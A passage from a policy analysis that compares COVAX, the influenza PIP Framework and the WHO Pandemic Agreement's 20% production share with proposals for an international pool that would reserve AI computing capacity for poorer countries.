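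The first doses also came quickly by past standards. A poorer country began using COVAX vaccine 39 days after vaccination started in a rich one. In the 2009 pandemic, African countries that applied for donated vaccine waited an average of 261 days to receive any.

Reddy and Acharya's figures are compatible with this defence. By November 2022, low-income countries had received about a fifth as many doses per person as high-income countries. COVAX supplied most of the very few doses that the poorest countries received. Somewhat better-off members depended on it less, and it supplied 41% of doses across the 87 eligible countries in Reddy and Acharya's analysis.

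UNICEF reports a smaller gap, with 57% of people in the eligible countries fully vaccinated by the end of COVAX, against 67% worldwide. The 57% average includes India, which has more than a billion people and relied mainly on domestically made vaccines, so it is a weak indicator of coverage in the poorest eligible countries.

In its reply to the first evaluation, Gavi called the critique "generally balanced".

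In 2022 COVAX had a surplus of vaccines. Donated doses arrived in large numbers as demand fell, and COVAX still had contracts to buy more. It renegotiated them, which reduced waste and saved money. RTI International is unsure how this will affect future joint buyers, since manufacturers may remember that COVAX ordered doses and then asked to be released from the contracts.

### Having cash on the first day

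Agarwal and Reed propose a permanent buyer with a credit line of about $20 billion, which it could use as soon as the WHO declared a pandemic. Donors gave roughly this amount for vaccines, tests and treatments in the first two years of COVID-19, so the proposal mainly changes when the money arrives. Someone has to promise to repay the loan, and they offer four possibilities:

- Donor governments sign binding pledges. A related fund already raises money for Gavi by selling bonds backed by such pledges.
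- Poorer countries guarantee the loan together. The African Union's vaccine buyer borrowed from the African Export-Import Bank in 2021.
- Investors buy bonds and lose their money if a pandemic occurs. Until then they collect interest, which donors or poorer countries have to pay every year.
- The lender accepts the risk, and its shareholders replace the money afterwards if nobody else does.

Binding pledges are probably the cheapest option, since rich governments borrow at low rates. But Reddy and Acharya's objection applies to them, because governments would be committing in advance to finance a competitor. Governments may be more willing to sign between pandemics, when no one is short of vaccine, than after one has begun.

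In 2024, Gavi set up a smaller version, the First Response Fund, which makes up to $500 million available at the start of an emergency. That September, five weeks after the WHO declared an emergency over mpox, Gavi used the fund to order 500,000 doses of vaccine. The fund is larger than the $300 million COVAX had when it began, but it is a fortieth of what Agarwal and Reed recommend. The mpox order was also a fairly easy test because the vaccine already existed and the quantity was small.

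### Buying AI capacity together

The Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues propose would buy access to AI models for poorer countries, much as COVAX bought vaccines. It could combine orders from many ministries, hospitals and universities and divide them among several developers. No member would then depend on one company, and the large combined order might bring a discount.

The pool's competitors would mostly be companies, which book computing power years ahead. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing power from Amazon over seven years, about three times what COVAX raised for poorer countries. Developers use this capacity partly to serve paying customers, so the pool would compete with those customers for access to closed models. If the pool ran open-weight models itself, it would compete with the developers for chips.

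At list prices, COVAX's budget would buy few AI answers per person. The $300 million of June 2020 would buy 7.5 trillion output tokens at $40 per million, or 7.5 billion answers of 1,000 tokens. Excluding India, the eligible countries have about 2.6 billion people, so each person would get about three answers. The $10 billion of June 2021 would buy fewer than 100 each. Cheaper models would provide more answers, but a pool of this size would do better to buy access for named institutions than for whole populations.

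The order of delivery would also work differently. A vaccine factory that has filled Britain's order can start on Ghana's, but a chip reserved under a seven-year contract stays occupied the whole time. A late buyer has to wait for a contract to end or for someone to build another data centre. Signing five months late could therefore delay access by much more than the four months that Agarwal and Reed estimate for vaccines, or not at all if a developer had spare capacity.

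The date of first delivery, which Agarwal and Reed used as their measure, would be almost meaningless for AI because a developer can open an account in minutes. An international body could announce on its first day that 92 countries had access, even if users there ran into usage limits every afternoon.

Advance payment would be most useful before a data centre is built. A pool that prepaid for part of a new data centre would give the builder cash and a guaranteed customer, as a vaccine prepayment does for a manufacturer. The builder could borrow against the order and install more chips than it otherwise would, so the pool would add capacity and not just displace other customers. This works only if chips and electricity are available. If every chip for the next two years is already sold, the pool's money would mostly raise the price.

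A vaccine bought early may fail, whereas computing bought early will almost certainly work but may be overpriced by the time it arrives. A pool that had fixed the previous generation's token price for five years would already be paying more than ordinary customers. A pool should instead reserve a fixed amount of capacity at a price that falls whenever the public price does. The contract, like a licence to run the weights locally, should also cover new models as they appear.

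A vaccine contract can simply promise 10 million doses by June. An AI contract would have to specify a starting date, the number of tokens per minute at the busiest hour, and whose requests come first when demand exceeds capacity. It would also need a remedy if the developer fell short. A refund is little help to a hospital that has reorganised its work around the service, so the developer might have to pay for equivalent capacity from a competitor.

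The pool would need a way to check these promises. Cooper and colleagues recommend that future vaccine buyers insist on seeing manufacturers' delivery queues. The AI equivalent would be an auditor who could see how much capacity a developer controlled, for how long, and how much other customers had reserved. Capacity rented on short notice, like some of Anthropic's, can't support a five-year guarantee.

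Members would also have to be ready to use the computing time they bought, because unused hours are lost. Money to get COVID-19 vaccines from airports to patients came late. Gavi approved $775 million for this in June 2021, but only a small part had reached countries by the end of the year. An AI pool that paid for chips before its members had reliable internet connections, suitable software and trained staff would waste much of its budget. A right to resell idle hours would recover some of the money, though developers might refuse it for fear of distillation.

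Middle-income and rich countries that worry about losing access to American models might want to join the pool and pay their own way. Their money would help the pool sign larger contracts. Cooper and colleagues, writing after COVAX, advise a future vaccine pool to admit such members only if this does not endanger supply for the poorest. For AI, that could mean giving the donor-funded members their own reserved capacity, which richer members could not use at busy times.

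Even a well-written contract would not protect the pool from the supplier's government. COVAX had deals for ten vaccines and still ran short when one country stopped exports, because many of its early doses were due to come from there. An AI pool that signed with five developers would have the same weakness if all five were American. It would need some capacity under another government's control. At present, that means using Chinese developers or running open-weight models in data centres elsewhere, and accepting that the best open models are some months behind.

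## Reserving a share of production for an international body

COVAX had to bid for vaccine because no manufacturer owed it any. With a reserved share, each manufacturer would owe an international body a fixed percentage of its output, whatever other buyers offered. Governments took up the idea after the 2009 influenza pandemic, when the WHO had no claim on any manufacturer's output and had to ask for donations.

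### Donated vaccine in 2009 and 2010

The WHO declared H1N1 influenza a pandemic in June 2009. That September, PBS (2009) reported that 85 of the WHO's 193 member states had no access to vaccine. The United States had ordered 195 million doses and expected the first in early October. Two manufacturers, GlaxoSmithKline and Sanofi-Pasteur, had pledged 120 million doses to the WHO, and more pledges followed.

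Far less vaccine arrived than donors had pledged. The first three figures below come from WHO's *H1N1 Pandemic Vaccine Deployment Update* (2010). The last is the final count given by Porter, Goldin and colleagues, in *Does having a seasonal influenza program facilitate pandemic preparedness?*

| Stage | Doses |
|---|---|
| Pledged by August 2010 | About 200 million |
| Covered by signed agreements with donors | 122 million |
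| Delivered by 1 August 2010 | 60.5 million, to 65 countries |
| Delivered by the end, in November 2010 | 78 million, to 77 countries |

IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, describes the episode more favourably. Its *Research-based pharmaceutical industry welcomes main conclusions of 2009 flu pandemic response* says manufacturers committed over 80% of the 200 million doses, which would be more than 160 million. But by August 2010, signed agreements with all donors, including governments, covered only 122 million. Some of the shortfall probably reflects falling demand, since the pandemic was milder than many governments had feared.

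The doses also came late. The WHO had no doses to send until January 2010, and Porter and colleagues found that every shipment arrived after the first worldwide peak of disease. According to the WHO, Côte d'Ivoire received its 2.2 million doses on 28 July, 13 days before the pandemic officially ended. According to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the independent review of the response, concluded that most doses arrived long after they would have done the most good.

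A reserved share would have removed only part of this delay. From June to October hardly anyone had the vaccine, because manufacturers were still developing and producing it. A reserved share could have shortened the wait from October to January, when donors were putting their own citizens first. The United States had pledged 10% of its vaccine, but when production problems caused shortages, it held those doses back until all Americans at high risk had access, according to *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines*.

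From January, a country's own preparations mattered more. To receive vaccine, a government had to request it, sign an agreement with the WHO and submit a plan for distributing it. Of the 97 eligible countries, 14 never submitted a plan and 20 got no vaccine from the WHO. Of the other 77, 44 had regulatory delays, often because officials had no procedure for approving a vaccine in an emergency. Reserving a larger share of production wouldn't have removed such obstacles. *The operational impact of deploying SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* attributes much of the delay in Africa to them. Most doses there arrived after June 2010, and countries used only 62% of them.

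### Contracts with influenza vaccine makers

In 2011 WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, which replaced appeals for donations with contracts signed in advance. Companies sign the contracts in exchange for samples of new influenza viruses from a network of public laboratories that the WHO coordinates. The network supplies many of the samples they need to develop vaccines. Indonesia had shown in 2007 that this supply could stop, when it refused to share H5N1 bird flu samples because it had no assurance of getting the resulting vaccines.

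A company outside the network that receives these samples has to sign a Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2, or SMTA2. In the model contract that the WHO published in 2011, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs chooses at least two of six commitments:

1. Donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as the factory produces it.
2. Reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices.
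3. Donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine.
4. Reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices.
5. License its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms, which may include royalties.
6. License its technology without royalties, either to those manufacturers or to the WHO.

The "at least 10%" in these terms is a starting point, because a footnote lets the WHO negotiate anything from 5% to 20%. A vaccine maker could also choose the fifth and sixth options and owe no doses.

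In practice the companies' commitments have ended up close to the starting point. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* puts the total at about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, plus up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. The vaccine and antiviral commitments come from 15 contracts, five of them with multinational companies, according to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*. In the same document, WHO estimates that it has secured about four times as much vaccine as was available in the H1N1 pandemic. If the baseline is the 78 million doses donated then, the contracts would yield about 310 million doses, enough for one dose for roughly 4% of the world's population.

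Nobody knows whether the companies would deliver, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2010. The contracts cover only influenza, so COVID-19 didn't test them. The WHO reviews each manufacturer's contract at least every four years, which keeps the contracts up to date but can't show what a company would do if several governments demanded the same doses.

Some governments have their own contracts with vaccine makers. In August 2023, the UK Health Security Agency reserved production capacity with Seqirus under its *Agreement for the reservation of manufacturing capacity* (2023). A company can meet both a national contract and a WHO contract if it applies the WHO's percentage to each week's output. If it fills national orders first and applies the percentage to what remains, the WHO could wait for donations much as it did in 2009.

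### What Article 12.6 requires

Article 12 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement would extend this exchange beyond influenza. Countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens through a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, and manufacturers would share vaccines, treatments and tests.

Under paragraph 6, each participating manufacturer must give the WHO "rapid access targeting 20% of their real time production" in a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices. Real-time production is output as it leaves the factory during the emergency, so a company couldn't serve its richest customers for a year and then offer the surplus.

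Suppose a company makes 100 million doses a month. If it meets the target, the WHO gets 20 million of them each month, at least 10 million free. The company can't negotiate the free doses below 10 million, but the paid part has no minimum and comes "with flexibility based on the nature and capacity of each participating manufacturer". If the company persuaded the WHO that it could reserve only 3% at affordable prices, it would supply 13 million doses a month.

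| Term | What is firm | What is soft |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the share | Each participating manufacturer | The annex has yet to define "participating manufacturer" |
| Total share | Nothing | 20% is a target |
| Donation | At least 10% of production | Nothing in the percentage itself |
| Paid doses | The price must be affordable | The quantity is flexible, and "affordable" has no definition |
| Timing | The share comes from real-time production | "Rapid" has no deadline in days |
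| Legal form | A binding contract with the WHO | The contract's other terms |

In the first draft of the Agreement, from February 2023, the 20% share was only one of several options, as under the PIP Framework, but it was divided into 10% donated and 10% sold at affordable prices (KEI, 2023). The final text makes the donation compulsory for every participating manufacturer and leaves the size of the paid part open.

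Someone also has to fund the paid doses. Ten million doses a month would cost $40 million at $4 each, the price UNICEF reported for AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Gavi's $500 million First Response Fund would cover about a year of purchases from this one company.

Because the WHO would receive a percentage, it would share the risk of production problems. If the factory's output fell to 30 million doses, the target would fall to 6 million, whereas a customer with a fixed order could still demand the full amount. The WHO would also receive a smaller share of world supply if some manufacturers stayed out. For example, it would get 12% if participating companies made 60% of the world's vaccine.

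### Which emergencies count

The share applies only once the WHO's Director-General determines that there is a pandemic emergency. The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing these things. It must also require coordinated international action. The Director-General could therefore act before hospitals were full.

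Many outbreaks will fall short of this threshold. The WHO also declares public health emergencies of international concern, a broader category that included the spread of mpox in 2024. For these, Article 12.7 requires the annex to include "options regarding access" to vaccines, treatments and tests, but sets no percentage or minimum donation. A country facing an outbreak that threatened its neighbours but not the whole world might therefore get much less than the headline share, even if its own hospitals were overwhelmed.

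Influenza might also fall outside the new system. A draft of the annex quoted in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, October 2026) still left open whether to exclude influenza viruses, which the PIP Framework already covers. If negotiators exclude them, a company making 100 million doses a month would owe about 11 million of those doses in an influenza pandemic, at the average rate in the existing contracts, instead of 20 million.

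### An agreement that nobody can sign yet

The World Health Assembly, the WHO's decision-making body, adopted the Agreement on 20 May 2025. The share is in the main text, but no company owes the WHO anything under Article 12.6 today, because the article specifies what the PABS system "shall provide" and leaves the annex to set out that system.

Several steps remain:

1. Negotiators have to finish the annex. The Assembly wanted it by May 2026 and has since extended the deadline to May 2027.
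2. The Assembly has to adopt it.
3. Only then can states sign the Agreement.
4. Sixty states or regional organisations have to ratify it, and it enters into force 30 days after the sixtieth does so.
5. Manufacturers have to sign their contracts with the WHO.

When the ninth round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex opened on 2 November 2026, states had been unable to agree since July 2025 on how to share information about pathogens and the products developed from it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). African countries insist that access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits have equal standing. On 13 November, when the round was due to end, the member states reaffirmed their aim of having the annex ready for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

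Even if negotiators succeed, ratification will take time. The WHO's tobacco convention needed 40 ratifications and entered into force 21 months after the World Health Assembly adopted it. At the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029. Article 12.2 requires all parts of the PABS system to start together, so the WHO couldn't postpone the disputed rules on samples and start collecting vaccines sooner.

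The Assembly's resolution urges states to apply the relevant provisions voluntarily if a pandemic emergency begins before then. For any disease except influenza, the WHO would again depend largely on what governments and companies chose to give.

### What counts as production for an AI developer

Article 12.6 reserves a percentage of production, which is easy to measure when the product comes in vials and the WHO can count the boxes it receives. For a frontier model, "production" could mean tokens, computing time or model versions, and the choice would greatly affect what members got.

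Tokens are the obvious unit for measuring the reserved share because developers already count them for billing. But a token's value varies widely between input and output and between models, and a long-winded model would appear to produce more than a concise one.

The size of a percentage share also depends on which tokens count toward the total. Developers use their own models for coding and research. If this internal use didn't count as production, a developer could shrink the members' share by moving capacity from customers to its own staff. Counting it would require the developer to disclose how much it used, which would be useful information to competitors.

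Reserving computing time avoids some of these problems. A clause could reserve 20% of the hours that a developer's chips are used to answer requests. Members could use their hours for many answers from a small model or fewer from a large one, and the same share would provide more answers whenever the developer made its models more efficient. Chips differ in speed, so the treaty would need a conversion rate between them and a way to update it.

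If the clause reserved a share of all a developer's computing capacity, it would take away chips the developer was using to train its next model. Excluding training chips would make the burden much smaller, but a developer could then reduce its obligation by moving chips from running models to training.

Model versions are a poor unit for a share because nobody can deliver 20% of one, but a clause can still specify which versions the share must cover. For example, it could reserve computing time and let members use it on any model the developer currently sells.

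Members could count the tokens they received, as the WHO can count boxes, but they couldn't see the total from which the developer had calculated their percentage. If the share were computing time instead, an auditor could compare the developer's records with bills from the cloud companies that own many of the chips. Where a developer runs its own data centre, electricity use would give a rough check. Token counts would be harder to verify because they exist mainly in the developer's own logs.

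### A fifth of 50 trillion tokens

Suppose a provider serves 50 trillion tokens a day and the clause uses tokens as its unit. Members would get 10 trillion a day, half free and half at an affordable price.

The health ministry in the earlier example used 2,500 tokens to summarise each patient record, so 10 trillion tokens a day would cover 4 billion summaries. That is about one and a half summaries a day for each of the 2.6 billion people in COVAX's eligible countries outside India.

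At list prices for the leading models, each summary costs 3.6 cents, so the free half would be worth $72 million a day, or $26 billion a year. This overstates what the developer would lose, because much real traffic comes from free users, smaller models and discounted background work. If all 50 trillion tokens were sold at list prices, the developer would take in $263 billion a year, which is implausible for one company.

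The half reserved at affordable prices might go largely unused. With a 75% discount, like the one in the EU's rule for low-priced medicines, 5 trillion tokens would cost members $18 million a day, or about $6.6 billion a year. COVAX needed a global emergency to raise about $10 billion for poorer countries. Without a donor, many members would get only the free half.

#### Busy hours

A daily total doesn't specify when members get their tokens. If the provider's chips were fully used for eight hours a day, it could refuse members' requests then, serve them 174 million tokens a second for the other 16 hours, and still reach 10 trillion. A hospital that needed answers during the busy hours would get error messages, even though the provider was complying with the treaty.

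The AI equivalent of "real-time production" would therefore be a share of each minute's output. If the provider served 50 billion tokens in its busiest minute, members could claim up to 10 billion of them. The provider could sell whatever they didn't claim, so it would lose no money on days when members used little. On a busy day it would have to make paying customers wait, and it would presumably want to negotiate the kind of flexibility drug companies have obtained.

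Under one compromise, the developer would supply the free half only in quiet hours and the paid half at any time, and would lose much less revenue. Quiet hours would cover most of the working day in Nairobi, but members elsewhere might get their free tokens mostly at night.

#### Older models

A manufacturer can't satisfy Article 12.6 with leftover vaccine for another disease, because the share covers products for the pathogen causing the emergency. A clause that counted tokens would allow a similar substitution unless the drafters added a rule against it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as its leading model for the same number of tokens. OpenAI could deliver every promised token using Sol instead of the leading model, reducing the list value of its contribution by three quarters.

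A rule could apply the percentage to each model separately, so that members got a fifth of the best model's tokens and a fifth of the cheaper one's. The rule would then cover new models without a treaty amendment.

The rule wouldn't cover a model the developer kept for its own use or offered only to selected partners. A broad obligation attached to public release might encourage a developer to release its best models later or to fewer customers. Extending the share to restricted models would close this gap, but governments worried about misuse would object, with some reason, to giving dozens of countries automatic access to a model the developer considered too dangerous for general sale.

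Members would also need to check that they were getting the promised model. A provider under pressure could run a compressed version that was cheaper and slightly less accurate. An auditor could open an ordinary paid account, send the same difficult questions through it and the reserved service, and compare thousands of answers. This might not detect a very small difference, but it would detect the substitution of an older model.

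### What would replace the pandemic

Under the Pandemic Agreement, a vaccine maker would owe 20% of its products for one pathogen, and only while the emergency lasted. A permanent claim on 20% of an AI developer's capacity would apply to most of its business at all times, so copying the percentage without the emergency trigger would create a far heavier obligation.

A shortage of capacity is one possible trigger. Members would gain priority when, say, more than a certain fraction of their requests failed. This would protect them when they most needed it. However, the developer could avoid activating the clause by raising prices until demand fell, which would leave members unable to afford a service that worked perfectly.

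Reserving access for an external crisis, such as a serious epidemic or a large cyberattack, would be closer to the vaccine precedent. Hospitals and security agencies in member states could then get priority access to AI. For an epidemic, the treaty could use the WHO Director-General's existing power to declare an emergency. Governments have not agreed to accept any official's declaration of a cyber emergency, so the treaty would have to create such a post and define the threshold for a declaration.

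Of the three triggers, many governments would most want the one for events such as the American suspension of June 2026. It would be the least reliable, because an order that stopped commercial access would probably stop the reserved service too.

AI capacity can be redirected in an emergency faster than vaccines can be made. In 2009, even with a perfect contract, recipients would have had to wait for factories to make the first doses. An AI developer can change the order in which its chips process requests within minutes, so it wouldn't need to hold a large quantity permanently in reserve. A treaty could give members 2% of capacity at all times and raise the share to 20% in an emergency. In the illustration, the permanent 2% would be 1 trillion tokens a day, enough for 400 million record summaries.

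The smaller quota would also keep health ministry staff in practice. Porter and colleagues found that countries with a seasonal influenza programme were about twice as likely to complete the plan they needed to receive donated pandemic vaccine, probably because they already knew how to approve and distribute influenza vaccine. A ministry that used its 2% every week would have working accounts and trained staff when the larger share became available, while one that opened its first account during an emergency could spend much of that emergency deciding which patient records it was allowed to upload.

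## What makes producers honour the share

A vaccine maker that reserves a fifth of its output for the WHO gives up money in the months when its product is most valuable, and no international court can order it to sign up. The PIP Framework and the Pandemic Agreement instead rely on an exchange in which countries supply virus samples and genetic sequences, and the companies that use them promise products and money.

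### How Indonesia put a price on samples

Influenza viruses keep changing, so vaccine makers need recent samples. For decades, national laboratories sent samples to a WHO network, which passed suitable strains to companies without asking for anything in return.

By early 2007, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending virus samples after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia had provided the virus for free but would have had to wait for the vaccine, probably at a price it couldn't afford. In February it signed a preliminary agreement with the American company Baxter, which would receive samples and help Indonesia make its own vaccine.

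Supari relied on the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises states' sovereign rights over their genetic resources. Critics replied that a country withholding a dangerous virus put everyone at risk, including its own people. They were probably right, but that risk also gave Indonesia its bargaining power. WHO members began negotiating in 2007 and adopted the PIP Framework in 2011.

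Besides the contracts for doses, the Framework created an annual payment from companies that use the network to make influenza vaccines, drugs or tests. Together they pay $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run in 2010. Companies with larger influenza sales pay more. The WHO spends most of the money on laboratories, disease surveillance and regulators in countries that need them, and keeps some for a pandemic.

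Companies have been paying since 2012, so the payments have a track record, unlike the promised doses. The payments amount to well under 1% of the world's influenza vaccine sales. Influenza companies also return to the network every year for the strains in their seasonal vaccines, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. Makers of Ebola or coronavirus vaccines have much less need to return to the network.

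### Two designs for the annex

In December 2025 more than 80 developing countries proposed standard contracts for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS system. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, sets out the terms:

- Nobody receives a sample or a sequence without first accepting a contract.
- Commercial users pay up to 1.5% of gross revenue from each resulting product.
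- Manufacturers reserve the 20% share in lesser international emergencies too, at not-for-profit prices.
- Manufacturers license patents and know-how to the WHO, which can pass them on to companies in developing countries.
- A user that breaks the contract can lose access and face arbitration.

The payment alone would be a large change. Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine brought in about $37 billion in 2021, and 1.5% of that is $555 million, roughly 20 times what the whole industry pays each year under the PIP Framework.

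In July 2026 negotiators received two rival designs, a Federated Model from the Africa Group and a Hybrid Model from the European Union. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and legally binding contracts, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a "Geneva Telegram" from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The designs differ over who holds the data and when a user's obligations begin. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, give the fullest description. They work for Third World Network, a campaign group that opposes the EU's design.

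| | Federated Model | Hybrid Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence data | Stay in databases that countries choose, ideally their own; researchers analyse them there and take away the results | Go to databases that the WHO recognises, some of which allow anonymous downloads |
| Registration | Every user registers once | Depends on the database |
| Physical samples | The recipient accepts a standard agreement that includes benefit-sharing | The recipient always signs a shipping agreement, which need not include benefit-sharing |
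| Contract to share benefits | Before access | Before access, after it, or not at all, depending on the pathway |

The EU labels its pathways green, orange and red. On the green pathway, a company gets the sample without promising any benefits. On the orange pathway, it promises to sign a benefit contract later, although Shashikant and Ramakrishnan found no deadline for signing and no penalty for failing to sign. On the red pathway, it signs the contract before it gets the sample.

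*Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes an interview in which Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention defended the hybrid approach. She said scientists shared sequences on both open and restricted platforms in recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks, so a hybrid system reflects what they already do. She would add enforceable benefit-sharing and permanent identifiers that show how people use the data.

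The South Centre expects the open route to drive out the restricted one. If laboratories in two countries isolate similar variants, and only one country insists on a contract, companies will use the other country's variant. The country that insisted would then get no benefits and have little influence on the research. This seems right for closely related variants, but a country with the only samples of a new virus would be in a stronger position, at least until the virus spread to another country.

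The Federated Model has its own drawback, because researchers often want to combine sequences with other data on their own machines. The Federated Model cites a European genomics project that answers queries across 22 countries in 5 to 30 minutes. That is fast enough for looking up a mutation, but a company training a model on millions of sequences would need to run far more computation inside the system.

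#### Standard contracts or minimum terms

Negotiators also disagree about how much the annex should settle. It could contain complete contracts, or only binding minimum terms from which the WHO would negotiate a separate agreement with each manufacturer. Separate agreements can suit both small diagnostics companies and large vaccine manufacturers. But the WHO would be bargaining with companies whose products it badly needs, and when it could negotiate shares between 5% and 20% in its influenza contracts, the average was about 11%.

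With standard contracts, small countries would also need to examine the terms only once. Some governments sent 20 to 25 experts to the original negotiations, while African countries might send one or two, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

In September, almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the talks stressed contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Days earlier, the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). By mid-November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, but no agreement yet (News.at, 2026, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen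 über Pandemie-Abkommen*).

The drug industry is more willing to reserve products than to trade them for pathogen samples. In its Berlin Declaration of July 2022, it offered to set aside part of its real-time production for priority groups in lower-income countries. It expected rich governments to help pay, and it wanted immediate, unconditional access to pathogens. CEPI, which puts access terms in its own contracts, has also cautioned that benefit-sharing rules should not discourage innovative developers, according to Health Policy Watch's *Critical to Complete Pandemic Agreement by UN Meeting in 2026*.

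### How much a sample is worth to a company

Suppose a company expects to sell a billion doses at $10 each. If it instead donates 100 million of them and sells another 100 million to the WHO at $4, it gives up $1 billion on the donation and $600 million on the discount. It would accept these terms in exchange for the WHO's sample only if going without the sample would cost it more than $1.6 billion.

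Each month of delayed sales costs the company about $583 million in profit, so it should sign if the WHO's sample would save it about three months. If the sample's genetic sequence is already online, the sample saves no time and the company has no reason to sign.

COVID-19 was close to this second case. Chinese scientists published the virus's first genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna settled its vaccine's design within days, before it had any physical sample. In September 2026 James Love of Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), which campaigns for access to medicines, told negotiators that this would happen again. His *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) points out that the virus spread so widely that samples were easy to get, and that many countries have since signed agreements to share pathogens outside the WHO system. *'Equity' in the Pandemic Treaty*, by the legal scholars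 Hampton, Eccleston-Turner and colleagues (2023), had already called access and benefit-sharing a "false hope" for equity.

Love also argues that a country's contribution would be hard to trace if a company trained an AI model on millions of viral sequences and then used it to design a vaccine. The model doesn't store each sequence separately, so nobody could show that one country's sequence produced the design. Further training and laboratory tests would make the connection even harder to find.

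A contract can avoid some of this difficulty. If a company downloading the data accepts obligations that cover any product it later makes against that pathogen, the WHO doesn't need to prove which sequence mattered. Love's first objection still applies, since a company can avoid the contract by getting the data from someone else.

Pakistan answered that objection in November, speaking for the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region. Cullinan reported its representative as saying that "availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". Getting a vaccine three months sooner would be valuable even if the virus eventually turned up elsewhere. Lawfulness may matter too, because a company that uses a sample in breach of a country's biodiversity laws risks a lawsuit there.

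Pakistan also argued that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return. Love's proposal could persuade companies to hand over vaccines, but a government that gets nothing for reporting a new virus quickly would still have reasons to wait, including the travel bans that often follow. One developing-country delegate told Ramakrishnan that without access contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations to share".

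### Using market approval instead

Love would attach the obligation to the sale of the product. Under his draft text, each party to the Pandemic Agreement would require manufacturers to show a binding contract with the WHO before they could register or sell a pandemic product there. A manufacturer would owe the share whether or not it had used the WHO's samples. Its other products, and other uses of the same product, would be exempt.

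In the example, the company loses $7 of profit on each dose it can't sell, so being shut out of markets for 229 million doses would cost it as much as the WHO's share. Countries that buy 23% of its vaccine could therefore force it to sign, if they acted together.

The calculation assumes that the company can't sell those doses elsewhere. In the first year of a pandemic it probably can, because every manufacturer has more orders than vaccine. Market approval therefore gives governments the least leverage in that year, when the share matters most. A manufacturer would know that if Malawi's regulator turned it away for lacking a WHO contract, the refusal would mainly harm patients in Malawi.

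Rich countries could make a more credible threat, especially if they announced the rule years in advance, but their voters would also be waiting for vaccines. Love concedes that governments could ignore the obligations in an emergency and says this is true of any PABS system. He also suggests that donors should refuse to buy from manufacturers without contracts. This may be more practical, because a large buyer can write the condition into an order before any factory starts production.

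The two approaches can be combined. Love would keep contracts for access to samples but wouldn't rely on them alone. The South Centre wants governments to enforce the terms and make companies in their territory accept them. Together, these rules would give a company reasons to sign both when it needs the virus and when it wants to sell the vaccine.

### Companies and countries that stay out

Under the Pandemic Agreement, only "participating" manufacturers owe anything, and the draft annex of March 2026 let companies decide whether to participate. A government whose companies all stayed out would not have broken any rule. The South Centre objected that negotiators had dropped the requirement for a minimum number of participating manufacturers, so countries might have to share viruses before any company had promised a dose. Restoring the minimum would protect those countries but would also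 let a few reluctant companies delay the whole system.

The United States, home to Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, left the WHO in January 2026. American companies can still sign contracts with the WHO, and they still want to sell abroad, so the exchange could include them without their government's participation. But the United States has been seeking its own supply of samples through health-aid agreements with African governments, and each agreement gives American companies another way to get samples without a WHO contract. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2026) objects that such agreements require countries to share pathogens without firm commitments on the resulting medical products. Governments that depend on American money for HIV treatment may not realistically be able to refuse these terms.

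A signed contract may not produce doses on time either. By the end of March 2021 AstraZeneca had delivered about 30 million of the 120 million COVID-19 doses that the EU expected. The EU sued, and in June a Brussels court ordered the company to supply another 50 million by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose, more than five times the price of a dose. The ruling came quickly for a court case, but it gave the EU much less than it had asked for, and the contract required only the company's "best reasonable efforts". The WHO would need firmer wording and a penalty agreed in advance. Suspending a company's access to samples, as developing countries propose, would achieve little once the company had the virus.

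### What states could offer AI developers

An AI access clause has no obvious equivalent of the virus sample. Developers already have their chips, staff and training data, so countries would have to find something else developers want.

Data look like the closest match. Iceland worked with OpenAI in 2023 to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, and in return it got a model that wrote better Icelandic. But countries that supply data face the same problems as countries that supply sequences. Much of the material is already online, other speakers of the language can provide more, and once a developer has trained a model on the data, nobody can easily show what they contributed or take them back. National health records would be harder to replace. A country could keep them on its own computers and demand a contract for capacity before letting developers train there under supervision. This resembles the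 Federated Model, and patients might reasonably object.

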